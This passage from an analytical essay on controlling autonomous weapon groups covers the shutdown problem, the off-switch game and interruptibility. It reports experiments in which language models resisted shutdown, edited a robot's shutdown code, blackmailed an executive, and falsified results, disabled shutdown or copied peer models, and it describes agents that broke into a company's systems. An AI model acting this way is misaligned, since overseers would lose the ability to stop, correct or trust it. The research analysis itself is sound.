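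Finally, the argument that a machine would resist being stopped requires that nothing else in its goals outweigh what it gains by staying on. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a machine may have several goals, including respect for what people want. Staying on may help with one goal and harm another, so the conclusion doesn't follow until somebody specifies the goals and their weights. Thorstad is mainly concerned with machines that might wipe out humanity, and he points out that such a catastrophe would ruin most goals a machine could have. That point is less reassuring in the valley, where a robot could ignore a ceasefire for ten minutes and harm only the officer's goal.

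Omohundro intended the argument to apply to sufficiently powerful systems that examine and improve their own software. No weapon in service is known to do this. Two of the argument's premises therefore do not hold for simple weapon software, and the faults described in the previous section are much more likely than resistance to explain a failure to stop.

### How training can have the same effect

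Training can teach software to avoid being stopped even if the software has no model of itself. Engineers might train the valley robots in a simulator, giving each robot one point for every truck it turns back. On open ground, a robot would turn back ten trucks a day. Behind the ridge, it would turn back 9.5 on average because it would see the road later. On one simulated day in five, a stop order would arrive when half the trucks had come.

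The robot on open ground obeys the order and scores 5 on those days, so it averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 points. The robot behind the ridge never receives the order and keeps its average of 9.5. Training strengthens whatever scores better, so the software learns to go behind the ridge. If stop orders arrived on only one day in twenty, open ground would average 9.75 points and the software would learn to stay there instead. An inspector examining the finished software would find a preference for a certain kind of ground and nothing about stop orders.

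Engineers could remove the advantage by crediting a stopped robot with the points it would have earned that afternoon, which makes open ground worth 10 points again. But if they credit too many points, the robot gains by provoking a stop. Thorstad describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley with a similar result. Under six assumptions, an agent will prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it expects a better outcome with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it expects a worse one.

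Thorstad replies that preferences can depend on requests. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but once told to drop it, would rather drop it than keep it. Engineers could train a robot in the same way, by scoring it on obeying stop orders as well as on trucks. They would have to decide how much a disobeyed order should count relative to a truck, and include enough stop orders in training for the robot to learn to obey them.

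It is unclear how well such training carries over to new situations. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar constructed a mathematical setting in which most goals that fit an agent's training would lead it to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their result assumes that every goal consistent with the training is equally likely. Thorstad finds this implausible, because modern systems generalise. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This reply is good for large models trained on varied material, but weaker for a small controller trained in only one simulated valley.

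Armies also want robots that survive, and training for survival could teach a robot to resist being stopped. A robot rewarded for staying hidden and for working after damage is being rewarded for staying active. A shell and a stop order both end its activity, so it has to learn to avoid shells but accept stop orders. Thorstad reports on one proposed remedy, in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid games to show no preference between shorter and longer games. The agents did close to the best possible for each length of game, but they gave up coins they could have collected by making the game longer. An army might find that a robot with no preference for a longer mission also makes too little effort to avoid being shot.

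### A robot that gains by asking

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot has a reason not to disable its off switch. In the game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human allow or stop it. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but isn't sure what that is.

The robot in the valley might propose firing on a truck. Firing is worth 10 to the officer if it is right and −20 if it is wrong, and switching the robot off is worth 0. If the robot estimates a 70 per cent chance that firing is right, firing without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it asks and the officer always decides correctly, she allows the shot when it is right and stops it when it is wrong, so asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is 6 more than firing without asking.

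| Robot's confidence that firing is right | Fire at once | Ask an officer who never errs | Ask an officer who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 6.35 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

If the officer never makes a mistake, asking is never worse than firing at once, but the gain from asking shrinks to 0.2 when the robot is 99 per cent confident and to zero when it is 100 per cent confident. If the officer makes the wrong decision one time in twenty, the robot that is 99 per cent confident does better, by its own estimate, to fire without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that acting without asking is sometimes right. For example, they say a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

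These calculations use the robot's confidence, which may be mistaken. If the robot reports 99 per cent but is right only 70 per cent of the time, it fires without asking and averages 1, when asking the fallible officer would have averaged 6.35, so it bypasses her in just the cases where she would help most. Waiting also doesn't reduce the payoff in the game, but in practice a truck may drive past while the officer thinks. If the delay lowers the payoff by 0.5 on average, a robot that is 99 per cent confident has no reason to ask even a perfect officer.

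Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed in their examples of human error that people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any pattern of error and any beliefs the robot might have. The more serious objection is that the approach depends on the robot having the right aim. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists the approach's assumptions, including that the robot's only objective is to realise human preferences and that human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. A controller trained to earn points for trucks has a different objective. It may be unsure whether a vehicle is military, and could gain by asking someone with a better view. But when the officer orders a halt because of a ceasefire, the vehicle is still military and the points still count, so the robot gains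 nothing by obeying. To get the benefit described in the game, engineers would have to build a robot that treats her order as evidence that its scoring is wrong. No army is known to have such a robot.

### When stopping one robot changes the others

Stop orders can also affect robots that never receive one. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam sits in the front car and often takes over to brake. Bob, in the car behind, never takes over. Both cars learn from experience and score better when they travel fast. Adam doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. When it snows and Adam needs to brake, he is afraid to, even though his brakes still work.

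A separate stop circuit like the one described in the previous section wouldn't help Adam, since the stop mechanism already works. A robot group could learn something similar if its officer never stopped a robot while others depended on it for cover, because robots that bunched together would keep earning points while robots that spread out were stopped.

El Mhamdi and colleagues wanted interruptions to leave the learning process unchanged. Their standard requires learners to keep trying every action in every situation despite the interruptions. It also requires that what they learn from taking a given action in a given situation not depend on how often people interrupt.

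Learners that see only their own actions fail this standard. For example, suppose two robots in a valley, 5 and 12, score a point whenever both guard the same road. Without interruptions, robot 5 goes north on 80 days in 100. If people stop it at random on half of all days, and it stays in the south when stopped, it is in the north on 40 days and in the south on 60. Robot 12 then scores more often in the south and learns to go there, even though nobody has ever stopped it.

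El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that either of two changes solves the problem. The first is to let every robot see what all the others did. Robot 12 then learns that north is right when robot 5 goes north, and interruptions no longer mislead it. The second is to signal every robot whenever any robot has been interrupted, so that they all discard that step. With the 50 interrupted days removed, robot 5 is in the north on 40 of the remaining 50 days, which is 80 per cent again.

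Both remedies become harder to use in a large group. If each of twenty robots can take three actions, a robot that learns the value of every combination of actions must learn about 3.5 billion values for each situation. If people interrupt each robot independently on 5 per cent of steps, only 36 per cent of steps pass without any interruption, and the robots have to discard the rest.

The proofs also require a finite number of situations, full knowledge of the current one, and a learner that stores its estimates in a table. Combat robots have partial views and would probably use neural networks. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to later work, but warn that a network may learn too much from the situations that interruptions push it into. During training, the learners must also sometimes carry on despite an interruption so that they keep trying everything, which is acceptable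 in a simulator but not with armed robots. If engineers freeze the software before launch, it can't learn from stops during the mission, which removes part of the danger, but it keeps whatever it learned from stops in training.

### What language models did when told to shut down

Most recent experiments on shutdown use large language models, which are trained on text and can operate computers. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the instructions put shutdown above everything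 else, Grok 4's rate also fell to 2 per cent. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which counts over 100,000 trials in this work, gives a higher maximum, with some models getting round shutdown in up to 97 per cent of runs even when explicitly told to allow it.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. The team ran a similar test on the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs in each condition, and counted any response other than immediate compliance as a failure.

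| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Told to finish the tasks, then told of the shutdown | 7% |
| Warned beforehand to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told clearly that shutdown comes before the tasks, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown only after the tasks | 100% |

With the clear instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 runs. The last row is the most informative, because a model with a general drive to stay on should have resisted there too. The team doesn't rule out a mild preference for survival or claim that its wording would work everywhere. It sees a risk of accidents from unclear instructions, but little evidence that a model was following its own agenda.

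A commenter on the post objected that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is behaving as Omohundro predicted, even if clear instructions can override that behavior, and that nobody can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers replied that protecting a particular task is much narrower than seeking to survive in general. The two sides mostly agree about what happened in the experiment. Even the narrower behavior is a problem for an officer, because stop orders matter most while a robot still has work to do.

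Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a robot dog that patrolled a room under the control of a language model. When the model saw a person press a red button marked as the dog's shutdown, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing the relevant code. It did so in 52 of 100 simulated trials and 3 of 10 trials with the real dog, though ten trials are so few that the true rate for the real dog could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance rarer in simulation but didn't eliminate it. The model could also edit the software that was supposed to stop it, which weapons engineers should not permit.

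Experiments in more artificial settings have produced more alarming results. *The Law of Stop* describes one by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in which leading models faced replacement in a simulated company. They blackmailed the executive responsible in 79 to 96 per cent of runs. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates this as weak evidence of self-preservation, because the scenario offered harmful action as the only way to preserve the model's goal. The models may have been treating the scenario as a puzzle or playing a role.

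In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) used more ordinary situations, inserting stop requests into records of computer work. They tested seven models 63,000 times. The models could check whether a request carried the trusted operator's signature. The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of tests, depending on the type of work. Most did worse in an earlier round without signatures. Biyani and colleagues also hid unauthorised stop requests in files the models read, where the correct response was to carry on. The table shows five of the models on one set of tasks.

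| Model | Did not comply, signature available | Did not comply, no signature | Obeyed a hidden false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, the models that obeyed genuine stop requests most reliably were also among the easiest for an impostor to stop. A robot group that must obey its officer and ignore the enemy has the same problem, so these results support signing stop orders. But models sometimes failed to stop even after confirming that a signature was genuine, and these cases made up 61 per cent of the failures in the tests based on real developers' work. Some models responded that they were nearly finished or that the task came first. On the other tasks, most failures involved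 no refusal. The model simply issued its next command, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed these failures.

The chance that at least one robot will ignore a stop order also rises with the size of the group. If each of twenty robots independently ignored 3.6 per cent of stop orders, there would be about a 50 per cent chance that at least one would ignore any given order.

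### Models that protect other models

In a group, one machine may also interfere when people try to stop another. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, which learned from files or memory that they had worked with another AI system. The models sometimes falsified the other system's test results, disabled its shutdown mechanism or copied it to another server, at rates of up to 99 per cent. They did this most for systems that had cooperated well with them, and they protected themselves more when another system was present. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt hadn't mentioned protecting anyone.

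*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, ran five of the models 50 times in each condition. It confirmed that the effect exists and usually grows with the quality of past cooperation, but not its size. Results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also replaced the AI system with a human employee who would lose his job after a bad score, and four models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI system. Loyalty among machines is therefore a poor explanation, and the models may instead have learned from human writing not to get a good colleague fired.

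In July 2026, cooperating OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* reports that the agents had set up an unauthorised message board and helped one another in ways nobody had approved.

### From language models to weapons

None of these experiments tested a weapon. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about machines that refuse to be switched off, and their behavior depends heavily on how their instructions are worded. A small controller that steers a drone isn't trained on text, so it can't play the role of such a machine, and its makers can't fix it by rewording an instruction. For such a controller, the counterpart of an ambiguous instruction is a scoring rule that gives points for trucks but doesn't cover stop orders. The experiments with language models show how easily a capable system puts its task first when nobody has settled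 the priority, and that lesson applies to drone controllers better than any of the percentages do.

No weapon described so far is known to run on a language model, but the companies that make these models do work with armed forces. In December 2024 OpenAI and the American weapons maker Anduril announced a partnership on defences against drones, though this doesn't show that a language model decides when any weapon fires. A language model might more plausibly turn an officer's spoken orders into tactics for a group of robots and summarise their reports for her. It could then delay a stop without controlling a gun, by treating "cease fire" as an order to carry out after the current attack. Her stop order should therefore reach the robots by a route that doesn't pass through the model.

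Engineers can test learned controllers for this kind of avoidance before the robots are armed. They can train one copy of the controller without stop orders and another with a stop order on every fifth day, then run both in the same simulated scenes and compare where the robots go, how close together they stay and how often an order would reach them. In the ridge example, the first copy would keep the robots on open ground and the second would send them behind the ridge. The comparison would miss avoidance that appears only in situations the engineers didn't simulate, and a group that loses and repairs its members will create many such situations.

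## How much harm a loss of control could do

Simulator tests will miss some faults, so an army also has to ask how much harm its robots could do before people regain control. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls this a weapon's damage potential. It depends on the weapon's payload, targets, speed of attack, ammunition supply and range, and on how long people take to notice and correct a fault.

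Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its crew has chosen. Harpy, an Israeli weapon, can circle for more than two and a half hours and attacks a radar it finds by itself. If the same fault made both mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, Harpy would have over thirty times as long to find a friendly radar. Each could hit only one target, but a drone with the same software and several missiles could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

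### Counting attacks in the valley

For a robot group, the core of this measure is a multiplication:

Possible wrong attacks = robots × attacks per robot per hour × hours until people regain control

Suppose a fault makes the valley robots treat every vehicle as military, and each robot can attack one vehicle every two hours.

| Situation | Robots | Attacks per robot per hour | Hours | Possible wrong attacks |
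|---|---|---|---|---|
| The officer stops the group after six minutes | 20 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| The fault begins at noon, when contact ends | 20 | 0.5 | 18 | 180 |
| The same, but only one robot is faulty | 1 | 0.5 | 18 | 9 |
| One robot is faulty and all the others act on its sightings | 20 | 0.5 | 18 | 180 |
| Nobody can stop the group until its batteries run out | 20 | 0.5 | 96 | 960 |

Other limits usually keep the actual number of attacks lower. If each robot has two cartridges, the group can make at most 40 attacks. If only ten civilian vehicles pass that night, it can attack at most ten. If the nearby town empties and 400 cars pass, ammunition again limits the group to 40 attacks. The number of victims also depends on which vehicles are attacked, since one may be a tractor and the next a full bus.

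The hours of lost control start when the fault begins, and people may need a long time to understand what is wrong. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the first chain of failures took 13 seconds. According to Scharre, the control room had some 2,000 alarms, and the operators took two hours and twenty minutes to discover that a valve was stuck open.

Shared software makes robots more likely to fail together. If each of the twenty robots independently had a 1 per cent chance of a fault on a given night, the army could expect an average of 0.2 faulty robots a night and would practically never see all twenty fail. If the fault is in software that all twenty share, and the same event triggers it everywhere, the average is still 0.2, but the whole group fails on one night in a hundred. Scharre reports that when eight American F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their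 first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down. He thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make precisely the same mistake. If an army has fifty such groups in fifty valleys, all running the same software, the worst case is fifty times as large. However, one correction also repairs every robot that can receive it.

Cooperation can spread an error even when only one robot has the fault, as the fourth row shows. It can also raise the attack rate, because the group sends whichever robot can fire soonest. But engineers can also use cooperation to catch errors. If each robot misidentifies one civilian vehicle in 200, and two robots must agree before either fires, both will misidentify the same vehicle only once in 40,000, provided their errors are independent. Two robots with the same software, looking at the same truck in the same fog, may well make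 the same error, and then the second check adds little.

Repair mainly lets the robots operate for more hours and keeps their number from falling. If they can also take cartridges from wrecked robots, losing a robot no longer reduces the group's ammunition.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft even though people were supervising them. The batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

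The first was the British Tornado whose two crewmen died near the Kuwaiti border on 23 March, at 2.48 in the morning according to the Royal Air Force. The battery's software compared the jet's speed, height and angle of descent with criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the screen then showed the battery's crew a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The battery also sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Tornado's equipment for answering had probably lost power, though it seemed to the men on board to be working. The battery destroyed the jet within three minutes of the software classifying it as a missile.

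The battery's crew had little to check the screen against. They were in "autonomous mode", which apparently meant that the battery was working without its communications suite, not that it fired by itself. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), training had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years, and operators had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air.

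The inquiries agreed that the crew had followed its rules but stressed different causes. US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty equipment, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The British board of inquiry found no single cause, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 2004). The UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* lists the classification criteria, the rules for firing, the crew's training and the battery's isolation among the contributory factors. The British account is more useful for judging future weapons, because a different aircraft with the same electrical fault would have been judged by the same criteria and by a crew with the same training.

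The Defense Science Board also pointed out that real targets were rare. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the software had mistaken one flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would have produced about ten false alarms, slightly more than the number of real missiles. An operator who trusted every alarm could then be wrong about half the time, even though the system correctly classified 3,999 of every 4,000 flights. The board acknowledged that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system, but it recommended giving operators more control.

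After the first shootdown, the Army kept Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April, a battery falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of radar interference. According to Scharre, the operator switched the system to "ready" to prepare for an attack, without realising or remembering that it was set to fire automatically. It fired a missile that hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators could not establish why the missile had turned towards that aircraft. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to him, destroying it but killing no one.

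Scharre concludes that people kept the Patriot's errors from multiplying. He thinks a battery nobody could observe or halt might have shot down far more friendly aircraft. That is plausible, because Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, but nobody can test it. The record shows only that human approval didn't prevent the first error and that the human decision to put the batteries on standby didn't prevent the second, though that decision probably reduced the chances of further errors.

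### When two groups react to each other

A group of robots with no faults can still do great harm if an opposing group responds to it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) considers two swarms facing each other at close range during a political crisis. Each has to react to signs of attack within a fraction of a second, because the side that waits may lose its robots before it can use them. A sudden movement, or a glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame, could then start the shooting.

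Suppose two sides, A and B, program their robots to answer every shot with two. One of A's robots mistakes a glint for a shot, so A fires twice. B answers with four shots, A with eight, and so on. If each answer takes a second, the two groups fire 126 shots in six seconds, before the officer in charge of either group has worked out what is happening.

If B instead answers only one shot in four, the exchange halves with every round, on average, and soon dies out. An exchange grows only if the product of the two ratios is greater than 1. The product was 2 × 2 = 4 in the first case and is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 here. Each army knows its own ratio, but the other side keeps its ratio secret and may change it overnight, so neither can test beforehand whether the two groups will escalate. An army can still limit how many shots its own robots may fire without a new human decision, and this works whatever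 the other side has programmed.

Trading programs have produced similar spirals. In April 2011, the pricing software of two Amazon sellers raised an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million, because each program based its price on the other's. Nobody paid that price. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 10 per cent within minutes. Regulators first blamed a program that took twenty minutes to complete a sale that would normally take several hours, and the high-speed trading programs that reacted to it. But Scharre notes that other researchers dispute this account, and that prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. The textbook is therefore the clearer example of programs driving each other to an absurd result.

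War differs from these commercial cases in ways that make a loss of control both more and less dangerous. One of the booksellers eventually intervened, and stock exchanges have "circuit breakers" that suspend trading when prices fall too fast. On a single day in August 2015 these tripped more than 1,000 times. Scharre, like Altmann and Sauer, stresses that no authority can suspend a battle in the same way. Deaths also can't be reversed, as mistaken trades can. But a program can change a price thousands of times a second without using anything up, while a robot has to aim, move and reload, and has less ammunition after each shot.

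A few minutes to think can prevent a disaster. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real first strike would involve more than five, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds, not launches. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. Petrov had time to doubt the warning because ballistic missiles take ten to thirty minutes to arrive. An officer would not have that time if two robot groups were a few hundred metres apart.

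The worst consequences could come from swarms attacking nuclear weapons or the antennas and sensors that serve them, a danger Altmann and Sauer warn about. Even if such an attack were unlikely to succeed, the possibility would make nuclear powers more nervous. Johnson, in *Artificial intelligence, drone swarming and escalation risks in future warfare*, likewise fears that nuclear-armed states would feel pressure to use their weapons before losing them. Verbruggen adds that even unarmed swarms can escalate a conflict if the other side misreads their purpose.

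The Forge, an Australian defence publication, cites proponents who argue that autonomous weapons are not escalatory because they put fewer soldiers at risk. An army that loses a robot may feel less need to retaliate than one that loses a platoon. Altmann and Sauer draw the opposite conclusion, because leaders who risk no soldiers may send armed forces into places they would otherwise avoid. They accept that an escalating spiral between machines requires robots on both sides. The valley group faces trucks with human drivers, so it could start a massacre but not a six-second exchange with another swarm.

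### When the wrong person is in control

An enemy who steals the secret key that signs the officer's orders can direct, predict and stop the robots at least as well as the officer could. A robot can therefore obey its operator perfectly and still be out of legitimate control.

Human soldiers provide some protection against this. Scharre points out that they would probably ignore a radio order to attack their own side, and would question target coordinates that matched their own base. A robot refuses such an order only if somebody has programmed it to. Engineers can build in limits that no order can override, such as never firing outside the valley. These limits would restrain a thief who has only the key for orders, but not one who can also install new software.

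A captured robot doesn't give the enemy this power unless it contains the key, but it may reveal how the software recognises targets, as the drone computer in Zaporizhzhia did. The enemy can use that knowledge to avoid attacks or to provoke them. If the valley robots recognise military trucks by their shape and colour, an enemy might disguise a refugee convoy to match. Altmann and Sauer also note that thieves can easily copy software, so an army may one day face robots that use its own methods.

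An army that fears hacking might prefer robots that can't receive orders at all, like the Molniya drones without radios. Scharre calls this a strange choice. It prevents hacking by radio, but an enemy can still plant malicious software during maintenance, and the army then has no way to take back control. A takeover becomes less likely, but it would last longer.

An insider, such as a general with valid keys, could use the robots in a coup without stealing anything. Suppose he moves the valley group to the capital and orders it to keep vehicles away from parliament. The robots would check only his signature. If he gave the job to twenty soldiers instead, and each independently had a one-in-five chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be 0.8^20, or about 1 per cent. Soldiers influence one another, so the real chance could be much higher or lower. But refusals mattered during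 the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, when members of the elite units assigned to storm the Russian parliament building declined to do it.

Soldiers aren't a reliable safeguard either, since many have carried out massacres when ordered to. Robots could make an unlawful order easier to trace, because its digital signature would show whose key authorised it. This would deter an insider who expects to face a court, but not one who expects to control the courts after a coup. Requiring two signatures helps against a single rogue officer, but not against a superior who appoints both signatories. Letting any one of several people sign an order to stop the robots may help more, because each could then prevent an unlawful order from being carried out, provided the superior can't cancel their keys first.

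### Why the harm may stay bounded

The argument that the harm would be bounded starts from physical limits. The valley robots have 40 cartridges, about four days of energy and no factory. When their supplies run out, the attacks end, even if every signature, filter and stop order has failed. Small drones are even more limited. Altmann and Sauer estimate that they carry at most a few hundred grams of payload and have little onboard power. Opposing forces also limit the harm, and the army could limit it by destroying the group with its own artillery, if its commanders accept that the group is lost.

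This argument assumes that nobody resupplies the robots, that they remain within reach of people who can destroy them, and that no single attack has consequences far beyond its direct damage. The first assumption fits current systems well, since people still supply their batteries and parts. Whether the third holds depends on where the robots are. Forty attacks in a remote valley could kill dozens or hundreds of people, but one attack on a nuclear warning radar might lead to far more deaths.

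A group of robots can also do lasting harm without firing. Scharre, crediting John Borrie of the UN's disarmament research institute, compares a weapon that no longer responds to commands to a "mad guard dog". People would have to stay out of the area, as they would a minefield, until they were sure every battery was dead.

### How it could become catastrophic

A runaway group could cause a catastrophe by its own attacks only if some of those limits disappeared. First, the group could be very large. Ten thousand robots with two cartridges each could make 20,000 attacks, and if they shared a fault, many of them might attack on the same night. Russia's monthly launches of Molniya drones suggest that using thousands of robots is already realistic, but most of those drones had pilots, and they didn't form one group that could fail together.

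Rare errors also become regular at large scale. Scharre observes that a one-in-10,000 chance of hitting friendly forces would produce hundreds of cases over millions of encounters. People are also poor at estimating such chances. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Armed forces can still greatly reduce accidents. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, then introduced a strict safety programme, and by 2003 had lost no submarine certified under that programme. Scharre doubts that many armies could apply such standards to all their autonomous weapons.

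If machines brought batteries and ammunition to the valley, the 96-hour limit in the table would no longer apply. If machines also built new robots, and the group doubled every month, twenty robots would become about 82,000 in a year. That calculation assumes that the supply of processors, motors, batteries and explosives also doubles every month, and no robot group is known to be able to produce these. Altmann and Sauer report plans to 3D-print large batches of Perdix, a small American drone that flew in a swarm of 103 in 2016. But a drone's body is easier to make than its other parts, and people would still control the supply of most of what goes into the drone.

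A capable AI system in command could also undermine the argument for bounded harm by planning around the limits. It might order fresh ammunition through the normal supply system, or tell its own side's artillery that the group was behaving normally. For this to happen, an army would have to give the system broad authority, the system would have to pursue something its commanders didn't want, and they would have to fail to notice in time. The shutdown experiments and the break-in at Hugging Face make it more plausible than when Scharre wrote that a system would pursue such a goal, but the agents in that break-in worked on computer networks, where software is easy to copy and ammunition isn't needed. Overton (2026), in *AI Weapons and the Danger of Losing Human Control*, worries that armies are using AI more in targeting just as AI becomes harder to understand.

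Competition may push armies to give AI that authority. Altmann and Sauer quote Bob Work, who said in 2016, as US deputy secretary of defense, that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines but might have to reconsider if a competitor was more willing to do so.

The case that harm would be limited is stronger for the groups of robots armies have now, as long as they are kept away from anything that could start a larger war. A catastrophe seems more likely to come from escalation between states, or from an insider, than from twenty robots that escape everyone's control. An insider who commands an army already has its depots, factories and repair crews, so he doesn't need machines that reproduce, but he does need the people who work there to keep supplying him. A driver who refuses to deliver batteries can now end the valley mission within days. If the army replaces the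 driver with a robot truck, it will need another way for people to cut off supplies, such as a depot gate that only a guard can open.

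## What law and ethics require of human control

An army can choose whether to fit its robots with a stop circuit or post a human guard at the depot, unless a law requires it to. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general law of war applies to an officer who sends out robots just as it does to one who orders an artillery strike.

Three rules of international humanitarian law matter most here. Under the rule of distinction, armed forces may attack only fighters and military objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires all feasible care, including calling off an attack when it becomes clear that it would break either of the other rules.

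The order to keep all vehicles out of the valley breaks the rule of distinction, because it covers tractors and ambulances. Even if the army corrected the order to allow attacks only on military trucks, one could break down beside a school bus at three in the afternoon. An officer with a radio link could call off the attack, but contact ended at noon, so the decision would depend on what the robots' software can recognise and weigh. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* argues that such cases challenge the law's basic assumptions, because a machine is making judgements that a person is legally expected to make. A military lawyer might reply that the law requires only feasible precautions, and that nobody can feasibly cancel an attack without a link. But the army also had a duty to take precautions when it planned the mission, and it chose to send out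 robots it couldn't reach.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The British disarmament group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013, in a paper on British policy towards autonomous weapons. The group is named after an article in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. In a 2016 briefing paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control. They added that a person who presses a button whenever a computer tells him to, without understanding the situation, doesn't really control the weapon either, and the word "meaningful" was meant to exclude such cases.

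Moyes, who leads Article 36, has since made the test more specific. According to Burak Oktenli's *Whose Decision Was It?* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Moyes thinks human decisions stop being meaningful if nobody knows how the machine reached its conclusion, where its information came from or how old it was. An officer who approves an attack on a truck would therefore need to know that robot 5 sighted it, and whether it did so ten seconds or ten minutes ago.

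The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Tracing means that the system's actions can be traced back to at least one designer or user who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for those actions.

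A weapon could meet both conditions without anyone steering or monitoring it, even if it had no radio. Having an operator approve every shot does not guarantee that it meets either one.

### A group that has changed since launch

In the auction example, the officer had accepted drone B for target 2 because it carried smaller bombs. After B was lost, the lowest-bid rule assigned the target to drone A. Suppose the officer wanted smaller bombs because the target stands beside a house.

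Tracking can be tested by changing the reason and checking whether the group would act differently. A would still take over target 2 if the house were a hospital or if there were no building at all, because the rule depends only on distance. The rule didn't track the officer's reason before the loss either, since the drone it selected, B, just happened to have the smallest bombs. Engineers could solve this by barring any drone with large bombs from target 2. The group would then track her reason however often it reassigned the target, although it might not attack the target if no suitable drone survived.

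Tracing fails here for another reason, which is that the engineer and the officer could have foreseen the strike only by pooling their knowledge. The engineer knows how the rule reassigns targets but doesn't know about the house, while the officer knows about the house but not that A will take over. The army could train the officer in the rule, or have the software show her before launch which robot would replace which. With twenty robots, there would be 20 plans for the loss of one robot, 190 for the loss of two and 1,140 for the loss of three. She might read the first 20, but beyond those she would have to rely on restrictions that bind every replacement.

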